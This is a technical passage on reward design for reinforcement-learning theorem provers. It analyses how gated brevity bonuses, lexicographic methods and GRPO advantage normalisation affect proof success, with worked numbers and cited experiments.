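If no policy can produce an accepted proof, every policy earns 0 under the gated reward, so they all tie. Inclusion still holds, but only because every policy has a success probability of zero. Trainers can largely avoid such theorems. Ji and colleagues keep only statements that their starting model proved in one to four of eight attempts, so every training theorem has at least one known proof.

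A shorter length limit can again rule out known proofs. *DLER* (2025), another system for reasoning in ordinary language, cuts off each answer at a target length and gives a reward of 0 to any answer that exceeds it. An optimal policy under this rule has the highest possible success within the new limit, which may be lower than under the old limit. The drop in success depends on how hard the problems are. Arora and Zanette tested a 7-billion-parameter model with different cutoffs, before any training of their own. Lowering the cutoff from 32,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its accuracy on grade-school problems (92.6 against 92.3 percent), but accuracy fell from 55.7 to 41.0 percent on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

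The assumption of a consistent verdict fails when acceptance depends on clock time. Under the 15-second limit that Kim and Yun use, Lean may finish checking a proof on an idle machine and run out of time on a busy one. The same script is then accepted with some probability between 0 and 1, and the proof of inclusion no longer applies. A limit in heartbeats would make the verdict repeatable, but the example prompt that Ji and colleagues print sets Lean's heartbeat limit to 0, which turns it off. With that setting, something outside Lean has to stop a runaway search, usually a clock.

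The proof also assumes that training maximizes expected reward and nothing else. Many trainers, Kim and Yun among them, subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model before training. In idealized form, with κ as the weight of this penalty, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(R/κ).

The optimal policy now gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, so success is no longer certain even when the verdict is the only reward. The scale of the reward also matters. Suppose the reference model succeeds 1 percent of the time and κ = 0.1. With a reward of 1 for every accepted proof, the optimal policy succeeds 99.6 percent of the time. If a length penalty cuts that reward to 0.5 for every accepted proof, the optimal policy succeeds only 60 percent of the time.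 An additive bonus can only raise success here, because it never lowers the reward for an accepted proof below 1. At the weight Arora and Zanette use, 0.001, the difference is negligible, but a trainer who uses a much larger weight has a reason to prefer a bonus to a penalty.

The strongest assumption is that the policy can choose any output. To put all its probability on accepted proofs, a model must in effect predict perfectly which of its outputs Lean will accept. A real prover writes each proof before Lean checks it, and when success is uncertain, inclusion can fail.

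### From the optimum to a trained model

Arora and Zanette's experiments show that inclusion does not guarantee unchanged success. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters for 100 steps each, at five values of α from 0 to 0.4. All five values satisfy the condition of their proposition, under which accuracy at the optimum is 100 percent. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowered the larger model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 93.6 to 82.3 percent and shortened its average answer from 1,346 tokens to 106. On a harder set, MATH500, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 73.0 percent. A mild penalty reduced accuracy much less. At α = 0.1, the larger model used about 15 percent fewer tokens on MATH500 than at α = 0, and its accuracy fell from 92.7 to 92.1 percent.

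These results don't contradict the proposition, because training had not reached the optimum it describes. Even the models trained without a length penalty were well short of perfect accuracy. Arora and Zanette suspect that the strongest penalty shortened answers too quickly for the model to adapt. Part of the loss may be specific to models that reason in ordinary language, where the penalized length includes the reasoning, so a shorter answer leaves less room to work out the problem. A brevity bonus that counts only the final Lean script wouldn't restrict the reasoning before it.

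There is little evidence from provers. Ji and colleagues added rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback to the verdict and report no favorable results. The way training compares attempts can also cause problems. *Think Twice* (2026) found that a gated length reward made long correct answers less likely on easy problems, even though the reward passes the test above.

Since training may never reach an optimal policy, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential-based shaping does this because it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. A bonus for better proofs can't, because two rewards rank all distributions over outputs in the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. When accepted proofs differ in their bonus, V(1 + βb) is not related to V in this way, so for any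 positive β there are two policies whose ranking under the gated reward differs from their ranking by success probability.

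## When a prover gives up some success for a larger bonus

The running example contains two such policies once the prover is less than perfect. Suppose that, across the family of inequalities, the structured proof passes on 90 percent of theorems and the one-line call on 80 percent, and that the model can't predict which theorems the call will fail on. A policy that always writes the structured proof has an expected gated reward of 0.9, because its bonus is 0. A policy that always writes the call has an expected gated reward of 0.8(1 + β), which is larger once β exceeds 0.125. At β = 0.5 this reward is 1.2, so the optimal policy fails on 20 percent of theorems when it could fail on only 10 percent.

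In general, let p be a policy's success probability and m the mean bonus among its accepted proofs. Rejected outputs earn nothing, so

expected gated reward = p(1 + βm).

A policy can raise the product of its success rate and its bonus by increasing either one, so a larger bonus can make up for a lower success rate. A model that correctly predicted Lean's verdicts could avoid this tradeoff by writing the one-line call wherever it would pass and the structured proof elsewhere.

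Mixing the two styles at random earns a weighted average of their rewards, so it never beats the better style. The optimal success rate therefore drops straight from 90 percent to 80 percent as β passes 0.125. This threshold depends on how the trainer scores brevity. If the structured proof had b = 0.4 and the call b = 0.8, the call would earn more only above β = 0.36, because the difference in bonus would be smaller.

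### How much success the optimum can lose

A simple bound limits the loss for any set of policies, including those that a particular neural network can represent. Let P* be the highest success probability in the set, averaged over the training theorems. Since b lies between 0 and 1, the gated reward R of every output satisfies

V ≤ R ≤ (1 + β)V.

Averaging over outputs and theorems preserves both inequalities. By the first, the most successful policy has an expected gated reward of at least P*. The policy that is optimal under the gated reward earns at least as much. By the second inequality, its expected reward is at most 1 + β times its success probability p. Therefore (1 + β)p ≥ P*, or

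p ≥ P*/(1 + β).

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy keeps at least 90.9 percent of the best success rate, and at β = 0.5 it keeps at least two thirds. To lose at most 5 percent of the successes, a trainer can set β to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If training stops at a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum, the same argument shows that its success rate p is at least (P* − ε)/(1 + β), where P* is the best success rate.

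No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the structured proof still succeeds 90 percent of the time and the one-line call 82 percent. At β = 0.1 the call has the higher expected reward, 0.902, and its success rate is just above the bound of 81.8 percent. If the bonuses of accepted proofs are known to lie in a narrower range, from b_min to b_max, the optimum keeps at least a fraction (1 + βb_min)/(1 + βb_max) of P*. With bonuses between 0.4 and 0.8 and β = 0.5, that fraction is 86 percent instead of 67.

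The bound applies to the average over theorems, so the whole loss can fall on a few of them. Suppose the structured style proves all 100 theorems in a set and the one-line call proves 90. A model that has to use one style throughout earns an average reward of 1 with structured proofs and 0.9(1 + β) with the call. At β = 0.12 the call earns 1.008, so the optimal choice is the call, which proves none of the other ten theorems. If the model can choose its policy separately for each theorem, the bound holds for each one, and the optimal policy would still prove those ten.

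The ungated reward V + βb has a weaker guarantee. It lies between V and V + β, and the same argument gives p ≥ P* − β. The ungated optimum can lose a fixed amount of success, however little there is to begin with, whereas the loss under the gated reward is at most a fraction of P*. With β = 0.1:

| Best success rate, P* | Gated optimum keeps at least | Ungated optimum keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
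| 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | no guarantee |
| 0.02 | 0.0182 | no guarantee |

The gate hardly changes the guarantee for a theorem that the model proves nine times in ten. The last row is closer to a prover's situation on hard problems. Suppose its serious attempts succeed 2 percent of the time and have an average b of 0.1. Under the ungated reward, they earn 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, while always writing `sorry` earns almost 0.1, so the optimum is to give up on the theorem. Under the gated reward, `sorry` earns 0, and the optimum has a success rate of at least 1.82 percent. The gate therefore matters for a limited prover even at the optimum, although β is below 1.

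The penalty form V(1 − βc) lies between (1 − β)V and V, so its optimum keeps at least (1 − β)P*. At Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty, 0.4, this bound guarantees only 60 percent of the best accuracy. Their larger model kept about 88 percent of its accuracy on grade-school problems. A limited model could lose that much even at its own optimum, which offers a second explanation for the accuracy their models lost. More training therefore wouldn't necessarily recover the loss.

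The improvement-only rule has no such floor, because an accepted proof can earn almost no reward. An edit that removes 90 percent of a proof and works one time in five has an expected reward of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an edit that removes 10 percent and always works.

### Whether a small enough weight restores strict priority

The bound approaches P* as β approaches 0, so a trainer might hope that below some positive weight the optimum loses no success at all. With finitely many policies, that is true. Let P₂ be the highest success probability below P*. A policy with success P₂ or less earns at most (1 + β)P₂, which is smaller than P* whenever

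β < (P* − P₂)/P₂.

In the running example, the threshold is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, as before. Below this threshold, only policies with success P* can be optimal, and among those the reward P*(1 + βm) is largest for the policies with the highest mean bonus, so the gated optimum is exactly the lexicographic one.

The result extends to random mixtures of finitely many policies, and it is a special case of an older theorem about linear programs, which optimize a linear function over a region with flat faces. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that for any linear program with ranked objectives, some set of weights makes the solutions of the weighted sum identical to the lexicographic solutions. The theorem applies to mixtures because a mixture's success probability, p, and expected gated bonus, pm, are weighted averages of its policies'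 values, and the gated reward, p + βpm, is a weighted sum of the two.

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit weight and a short proof. The data are whole numbers, since fractions can always be scaled to whole numbers. Any point that isn't lexicographically optimal has an improving direction from a finite list of whole-number steps of limited size. Along such a step, an objective changes by at least 1 if it changes at all, and the lower-priority objectives change by a limited amount. With a large enough weight N on the higher-priority objective, any change in it therefore outweighs the changes in the others. For a prover, β corresponds to 1/N.

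The argument relies on a smallest possible change in the first objective, and a model whose style can vary continuously has none. Suppose a parameter t between 0 and 0.9 controls how compactly the prover writes, with

p = 0.9 − t² and m = t.

At t = 0 the prover has its best success rate, 90 percent, and no bonus. The expected gated reward is

(0.9 − t²)(1 + βt) = 0.9 + 0.9βt − t² − βt³.

The expected reward has slope 0.9β at t = 0, so any positive weight β moves the optimum away from t = 0 and lowers success. Setting the derivative to zero gives t ≈ 0.45β for small β, so the loss of success, t², is about 0.2β². At β = 0.1 the exact optimum is t ≈ 0.045, and success falls from 90 to 89.8 percent. The general bound allows a fall to 81.8 percent.

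The trade is always worth making here because, near the top of a smooth curve, success falls with the square of the step while the bonus rises in proportion to it. If the curve had a sharp corner instead, such as p = 0.9 − t, the optimum would stay at t = 0 for any β up to 1.11. A flatter top increases the loss. With p = 0.9 − 0.1t², a style change lowers success less, so the optimum moves to a larger t, and at β = 0.1 success falls by 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.2.

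Neural networks normally fall under the smooth case. Where success is at its maximum, small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on p, so if any of them raises the mean bonus to first order, the gated reward increases in that direction. The exception is a network that approaches its best success only as its parameters grow without limit, as it would if it could become certain of an accepted proof. Computers store parameters with limited precision, which makes the number of policies finite, so some positive β would restore strict priority. But the gap between the best and second-best success rates could be far too small to measure, and a β smaller than that gap would leave the bonus with almost no influence on training.

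### Keeping the two rewards separate

Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks rewards by priority instead of combining them in a weighted sum. The algorithms of Skalse, Hammond and colleagues track each reward separately and use the second only to choose among options that the first leaves open.

One family of their algorithms uses action values, which are estimates of the total future reward after a given action. For a prover that writes one tactic at a time, the learner would estimate the chance of eventual success and the expected bonus for each possible next tactic. It keeps the tactics whose estimated success is within a tolerance τ of the best, narrows these to the ones whose expected bonus is within τ of the best, and picks one of them at random. It also tries random actions early in training, but less often as training continues. When it updates its estimate of the bonus, it considers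 only future actions that pass the filter for success, so the estimate excludes any bonus that would require a tactic with too low a chance of success.

In the running example, the prover first chooses between `nlinarith`, with a success estimate of 0.80, and the first line of the structured proof, with 0.90. A tolerance of 0.05 eliminates `nlinarith`, whatever its bonus. With a tolerance of 0.15, both pass the filter, and the prover chooses `nlinarith` for its larger bonus, giving up ten percentage points of estimated success.

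Skalse and colleagues prove that such a learner converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and either the learner discounts future rewards or every policy eventually reaches an end. The learning rates must also shrink suitably, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. A Lean prover can't come close to meeting this last condition, since its possible tactics include every string up to the length limit.

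The last condition is that the tolerance must be positive but smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in any state. Skalse and colleagues call this "quite strong" because a trainer generally can't know the smallest difference beforehand. The condition on β for finitely many policies also required knowing a gap. Read literally, the condition on the tolerance rules out exact ties, the only cases in which the second reward should matter. Presumably, the smallest difference is meant to be taken only over actions with unequal values.

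For a larger tolerance τ, they prove that the eventual loss in the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied at each step. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.1. A tolerance that looks negligible for one tactic can therefore add up to a significant loss over a long proof.

Their second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, as most language model training does. It first maximizes success and records the level reached, k. It then maximizes the second reward while keeping success at or above k − τ. To enforce this floor, it adds λ times the success probability to the objective and increases λ whenever success is below the floor. In practice, both stages run together, with slower learning for the second reward, and each update is a weighted sum of the two gradients.

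The algorithm therefore still uses a weight, but adjusts it during training instead of fixing it in advance. The smooth family, with the gated bonus as the second reward, shows why the algorithm needs a tolerance. With τ = 0.01, the constrained optimum is t = 0.1 and the multiplier settles at about 4.4, which corresponds to a gated reward with β = 0.23. With τ = 0.0001, the multiplier is about 45 and the corresponding β is about 0.022. At τ = 0, no finite multiplier holds the policy at t = 0.

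The convergence results for this second family are weaker. A lexicographic version of a standard algorithm has the same convergence guarantee as the original, with an error that depends on what the policy can represent. The guarantee is only local for one version and global for the other, but the global one assumes two-layer networks, and its error vanishes only as their width goes to infinity. No language model used as a prover meets these assumptions. The guarantees also apply only to the policy at the end of training, so success may drop during training.

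In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, a simulated car had to cross a busy intersection, with few collisions as the first priority and arrival at its destination as the second. Every algorithm collided about as often as a random driver but increased the reward for arriving. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully, because the learner improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. The same behavior could be harmful in a prover. On a theorem the model can't yet prove, a second reward of b alone would favor the shortest failure, just as the ungated bonus does. A lexicographic algorithm therefore needs the gate too, with Vb as its second reward.

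### A fixed threshold for success

A tolerance is relative to the best success rate the prover can achieve. A trainer can instead set an absolute threshold and treat all success rates above it as equal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey: a tolerance allows a trip 20 percent slower than the fastest possible, while a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes. With a threshold of 85 percent, the prover in the running example has to write the structured proof. With a threshold of 75 percent, both styles qualify, so the bonus favors the one-line call. On a theorem where the best possible success rate is 2 percent, no policy reaches either threshold, so only success counts. A threshold thus stops the bonus from reducing success on hard theorems, but it lets success on easy ones fall to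 the threshold.

The usual algorithm for this ordering, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, also filters actions by their estimated values. It has no convergence guarantee, because the equation that normally relates an action's value to the values of later actions doesn't hold for thresholded objectives. Earlier work found that it fails when the highest-priority reward accumulates during an episode, since it ignores what the agent has already collected. Tercan and Prabhu add a failure case closer to theorem proving, where that reward arrives only at the end.

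In one maze example, the agent's first objective is to reach the goal, which gives the only reward, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. If the agent discounts future rewards, every move except the last has a value below the threshold, so the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent can wander on good tiles and never arrive.

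A prover that writes one tactic at a time could fail in the same way if its second reward were for, say, avoiding tactics that readers dislike. It could apply harmless rewriting steps indefinitely while the theorem remained provable. A penalty for each tactic, like AlphaProof's, prevents this because every extra step lowers the reward. A prover that writes the whole script before Lean checks it avoids the problem because it submits the script as a single decision.

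Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Once success is above its threshold, their method takes the direction that would improve the second objective and tilts it toward the direction that improves success. The tilt is needed because training takes steps of finite size, and on a curved surface even a step in a direction where success has zero slope lowers success. This is the same squared loss as in the smooth family. On small mazes, the method learned a policy with 90 percent success in 7 of 10 runs when the first reward accumulated along the way, and in 4 of 10 when that reward came only at the end, as a proof checker's verdict does.

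### Why sampled attempts can't establish a tie

Even a perfect lexicographic algorithm would have to determine when two policies are equally successful, but a trainer can only estimate success from a finite number of attempts. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, study this difficulty in a simple setting where a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and observes a noisy score on each of several ranked objectives. Suppose two arms have exactly the same average on the first objective and one is better on the second. With enough data, the learner can identify the better arm on the second objective with near certainty, but it can never be sure that this arm is lexicographically optimal, because a tiny disadvantage on the first objective would produce almost the same data as a tie.

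A prover needs about 7,000 attempts in each style to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from an 89 percent one with 95 percent confidence. Distinguishing 90 percent from 89.9 percent takes about 700,000 attempts in each style. No number of attempts can confirm that two rates are exactly equal.

The problem is easier if the learner already knows the average scores of the best arm. Hüyük and Tekin show that its total expected loss then stays bounded however long it continues. A trainer rarely knows the best success rate a model could reach. For learners without such knowledge, Hüyük and Tekin give an algorithm that takes a tolerance ε. It computes a confidence interval for each arm and counts two arms as tied if their intervals overlap, directly or through a chain of other arms. It keeps sampling the arms that might have the best first score until their intervals are narrow relative to ε,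 and only then chooses by the last objective.

The concessions can accumulate because of the chains. In the proven bound, the average loss per round can approach ε(K − 1), where K is the number of arms. With 20 proof styles as the arms and ε = 0.01, that is 0.19. The learner can use a smaller ε when the planned number of rounds, T, is larger. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) makes the average loss fall at roughly the same rate, but the initial exploration becomes very long.

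One of their simulations closely resembles the prover's choice. The best arm scores 0.5 on both objectives. A second arm ties with it on the first objective and scores 0.4 on the second. A third scores 0.4 on the first and 0.9 on the second, so each choice of it loses 0.1 on the first objective. With the tolerance ε at about 0.32, well above that gap, the learner's total loss on the first objective over 100,000 rounds was 9,820. It must therefore have chosen the third arm in about 98 percent of rounds, which almost completely reversed the priority of the objectives. With ε = 0.1 the loss was 764, which means it chose the third arm in about 8 percent of rounds.

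Some tolerance is unavoidable, but an absolute one can be too loose when success is rare. With a tolerance of 0.05, a prover whose best success rate is 0.02 could stop proving the theorem, as it can under an ungated bonus. Skalse and colleagues also allow a tolerance proportional to the best value. If that tolerance lets the prover lose a fraction β/(1 + β) of its best success rate, P*, the guaranteed minimum is P*/(1 + β), the same as under the gated reward.

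The two methods still behave differently above that minimum. A lexicographic algorithm gives up success within the tolerance for any improvement in the bonus, while under the gated reward the bonus must be large enough to offset the loss. In the smooth family with β = 0.1, the gated optimum loses 0.2 percentage points of success. A lexicographic algorithm with the matching tolerance, about 9 percent, keeps making the proofs more compact until it has lost all 8.2 points that the tolerance allows.

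## How comparing attempts within a group changes the bonus

Expected reward determines which policy is best, but GRPO updates the model using each attempt's advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R). Under the gated reward, R_i = V_i(1 + βb_i), the mean and standard deviation both depend on the other attempts' bonuses, so the effect of a given β varies with how many attempts Lean accepts.

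### When Lean accepts every attempt

Suppose a prover makes 16 attempts at the simplest inequality in the running example, and Lean accepts them all. Under the verdict alone, the theorem would contribute nothing to the update. With the bonus, attempt i earns 1 + βb_i. The mean reward is 1 + β × (mean of b) and the standard deviation is β × (standard deviation of b), which gives

A_i = β(b_i − mean of b) / (β × standard deviation of b) = (b_i − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b).

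The weight β cancels. If eight attempts are one-line calls (b = 1) and eight are structured proofs (b = 0), each call has an advantage of +1 and each structured proof −1, whether β is 1 or 0.001. Under the verdict alone, accepted and rejected attempts get the same +1 and −1 when Lean accepts eight of 16. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so β matters again only if the spread of rewards is about as small as that constant.)

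*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the update when rewards are 0 or 1. The update points from the incorrect attempts toward the correct ones, and its coefficient is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G for k correct attempts out of G. This is 0.5 for an even split and 0 when all attempts have the same verdict. The same algebra applies when Lean accepts every attempt and the bonus takes two values, with short proofs replacing correct attempts and long proofs replacing incorrect ones. An even split between short and long proofs therefore also has a coefficient of 0.5, for any positive β.

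The scale of the bonus also cancels when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both groups. For a prover, a two-token difference in length between accepted proofs can therefore affect the advantages as much as a fifty-token difference.

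Verdicts alone don't cause this problem, because the standard deviation of a mixed group of 0s and 1s can't be very small. In groups of eight, it varies by a factor of at most 1.51, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. One of the paper's training runs with fractional rewards diverged, but another that also controlled output length did not. The paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

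Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, reach the same conclusion about the weight in a different setting. They train a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. Answers that match it earn 1, plus or minus up to 0.05 depending on a score for the reasoning, and all others earn −1. A matching answer therefore always earns more than a non-matching one. When all the answers match, however, the rewards differ only by the reasoning score, and its weight nearly cancels out, so even a random score would produce full-sized advantages.

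A bonus that is the same for every accepted attempt has no effect. It multiplies all the nonzero rewards by the same factor, and the division removes that factor, as *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Giving larger rewards for proofs of important theorems, for example, would leave every advantage unchanged.

### Why a small weight may not protect success

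The bound p ≥ P*/(1 + β) assumes that training maximizes expected reward. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much each theorem counts, so it can move toward a policy that violates the bound.

Suppose both styles always pass on half of the training theorems. On the other half, a structured proof passes 90 percent of the time and a one-line call passes 60 percent of the time. The model must use the same mix of styles on all theorems. If it always writes structured proofs, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and if it always writes calls, it succeeds 80 percent of the time. At β = 0.001, the bound guarantees that the optimal policy succeeds at least 94.9 percent of the time.

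Suppose the model uses each style half the time and trains with large groups. On the easy theorems, a call's advantage is 2 higher than a structured proof's. On the hard theorems, the average success rate is 75 percent and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a call's advantage is lower by only 0.3/0.43, or about 0.69, on average, and the update favors calls. At any other mix of the two styles, a call's advantage is at least 2 higher on the easy theorems and at most about 1 lower on the hard ones, so training keeps moving the model toward the policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time.

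An experiment on ordinary-language mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with plain GRPO and with Arora and Zanette's gated length penalty at two weights, with all models trained for 800 steps.

| Training | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 87.2 | 5,788 | 41.0 | 12,885 |
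| Gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 76.0 | 1,349 | 41.4 | 9,544 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 60.5 | 1,265 | 41.3 | 10,412 |
| Li, Lou and colleagues' method | 88.7 | 2,405 | 44.0 | 8,760 |

A penalty of at most 1 percent of the reward cut the average answer length on MATH500 by more than three quarters, almost as much as a penalty 20 times larger. On the harder AIME problems, where fewer groups would be entirely correct, answers shrank much less, without a large drop in scores. Arora and Zanette's own runs shortened MATH500 answers far less, even at a weight of 0.1. This may be because their method subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation, so β doesn't cancel, but their runs were also much shorter.

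Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, though. Li, Lou and colleagues multiply each reward by 1/(1 + α × length/mean length), which also produces full-sized advantages when every answer is correct, but their model scored higher than one trained with plain GRPO. They attribute the losses under Arora and Zanette's penalty to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easier problems.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) provides a more controlled result, using a bonus for diverse answers. For groups of four, it predicts that training should settle at a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. This bonus differs from a brevity bonus, but the result shows that the division can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

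### Keeping the weight by dropping the division

Without the division, the advantage in an all-accepted group is β(b_i − mean of b), so it still scales with β. With β = 0.1 and a group split evenly between short and long proofs, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. Under the verdict alone, a group split evenly between accepted and rejected attempts has advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. In the example with easy and hard theorems at β = 0.001, calls gain 0.001 on the easy theorems and lose about 0.3 on the hard ones, so training favors structured proofs.

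Gu and colleagues train their proof simplifier this way, in groups of eight candidates. Their reward has no separate weight β, but the size of each improvement still affects the advantage. If seven candidates shorten a proof by 10 percent and one shortens it by 12 percent, the best candidate's advantage is 0.0175. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would raise it to 2.65.

Results are mixed on whether dropping the division helps. In a diagnostic run described in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak without it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the output format. Without the division, the share of outputs with the correct format fell from 76 percent to zero, while accuracy fell only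 slightly, from 30.2 to 29.3 percent. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have been too small to learn from without the division to amplify it.

A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch. Every theorem then has the same divisor, so a small bonus stays small relative to the verdict, and the overall size of the update remains steady.

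### When an accepted proof gets a negative advantage

In a group with both accepted and rejected attempts, β doesn't cancel, but it determines when a long accepted proof falls below the group's mean reward. Let p be the accepted share of the group and q the share of accepted proofs that are short. Short proofs have b = 1 and long ones b = 0, so the mean reward is p(1 + βq). A long accepted proof earns 1, so its advantage is negative when

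p > 1/(1 + βq).

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign. When half of the accepted proofs are short, the threshold at β = 1 is 2/3, which a group of 16 exceeds once Lean accepts 11 attempts. At β = 0.5 the threshold is 0.8, so Lean must accept at least 13. At β = 0.1 it is 0.952, so Lean must accept all 16.

The following table gives the advantage of a long accepted proof in a group of 16 when half of the accepted proofs are short.

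| Accepted attempts | Verdict alone | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | +1.62 | +0.90 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| 12 | +0.58 | +0.47 | −0.16 |
| 14 | +0.38 | +0.23 | −0.46 |
| 16 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.1, the bonus makes little difference until the group has no failures left, and then a long proof's advantage drops to −1. A smaller β can prevent long proofs from having negative advantages in any group that includes a failure. The worst case is one failure, one long proof and 14 short ones, where the mean reward is (15 + 14β)/16. The long proof's reward is 1, so its advantage is negative only if the mean exceeds 1, which requires β to be above 1/14, or about 0.071. For a group of G attempts, the limit is 1/(G − 2).

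In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) blame this change of sign for much of the accuracy lost in training for shorter answers. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean over all six is 0.255, so the longest correct answer's advantage falls from about 1 to −0.17, even though half of the answers are wrong. But the penalty in this example is very strong. The rewards match Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 1, while Arora and Zanette used values of at most 0.4 in their experiments. With α = 0.4, the same answer's reward would be about 0.68, well above the group mean of 0.40.

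A correct proof can have a negative advantage even when the calculation is right. When a policy's expected gated reward exceeds 1, a long proof with no bonus receives less reward than the average attempt, so making it less likely raises the expected reward. This can cause problems when a neural network learns from a few attempts, because lowering the probability of one long proof raises the probability of other outputs, some of which fail. The update may also discourage careful derivations on harder theorems that have no short proof.

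Zhang and Zuo use a reweighting scheme that can make this worse. As the share of correct answers in a group rises, the scheme multiplies positive advantages by a smaller factor and negative ones by a larger factor. This is meant to penalize wrong answers more strongly on easy problems. When all the answers are correct, though, the negative advantages belong to correct answers of above-average length. With the published settings, the scheme multiplies these by about 1.50 and the positive advantages of the shorter answers by about 0.48. In their groups of eight, with a reward of −1 for errors and a mild length factor, a correct answer can have a negative advantage only when all eight are correct, which is when the factor for negative advantages is largest. Zhang and Zuo report gains from their full method, so any harm on easy problems didn't outweigh its benefits in their tests.

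### The Metis-1.6 experiment

*Think Twice*, the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a training run in which this change of sign may have reduced accuracy. Its author, Giulianno Vollmer, trained a 10-billion-parameter model called Logos to reason in ordinary language. In one stage, on mathematics and science problems, a correct answer earned 0.5 if it was longer than the median correct answer in its group and 1 otherwise. A wrong answer earned 0.

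Multiplying all these rewards by 2 gives the standard gated form with β = 1. Vollmer proves the corresponding threshold for a penalty λ on long correct answers:

p > (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − q)).

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, this is again 2/3, or about 11 correct answers out of 16. He divided advantages by a scale for the whole batch, so the weight didn't cancel in groups where every answer was correct. The sign change doesn't depend on that scale.

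Vollmer tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Training step | GPQA Diamond | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of this stage | 35.86% | 12.12% |
| 40 | 43.94% | 36.36% |
| 50 | 41.41% | 42.42% |
| 78 | 34.34% | 24.24% |

By step 78, the average share of correct answers per group had passed 56.7 percent, and some groups were above two thirds. Vollmer concludes that training was suppressing valid derivations of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. He argues that brevity itself was not the problem, because the model at step 40 was already scoring well on GPQA with short answers (a median of 1,122 tokens).

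The timing fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. By step 78 the median GPQA answer had shrunk to 676 tokens, so the model may have had too little room to reason. A positive bonus for the shortest correct answers could have shortened them that much without any negative advantages. The test sets are also small. The HMMT scores are multiples of 1/33, so on a set of 33 problems the fall from 42.42 to 24.24 percent would be a drop from 14 correct answers to 8. Measuring the decline from each test's best checkpoint makes it look larger, since chance partly determines which checkpoint is best. The HMMT score fell by about 18 points from its best checkpoint, but by only about 12 from step 40 to step 78.

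Vollmer's remedy was to set every negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. He didn't repeat this run with the remedy, but used it in later runs on other kinds of problems. The general-knowledge run raised the HMMT score from 12.12 to 33.33 percent, but the run without the remedy had already reached 36.36 percent by step 40. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the formula for when the advantage changes sign than for the claim that the sign change caused the loss of accuracy. It also involves no formal proofs.

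### Setting negative advantages to zero

Vollmer's remedy, called clamping, stops training from directly lowering the probability of a correct proof. Long proofs still become less likely when training raises the probability of short ones, because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1.

An idealized update can illustrate the effect of clamping. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(0.1 × A), where A is the output's advantage, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If every attempt succeeds and the model writes short and long proofs equally often, their advantages without clamping are +1 and −1, and one update lowers the share of long proofs from 50 to 45.0 percent. With clamping, the advantages are +1 and 0, and the share falls to 47.5 percent. The odds shift toward short proofs half as fast with clamping, but repeated updates still drive the share of long proofs toward zero.

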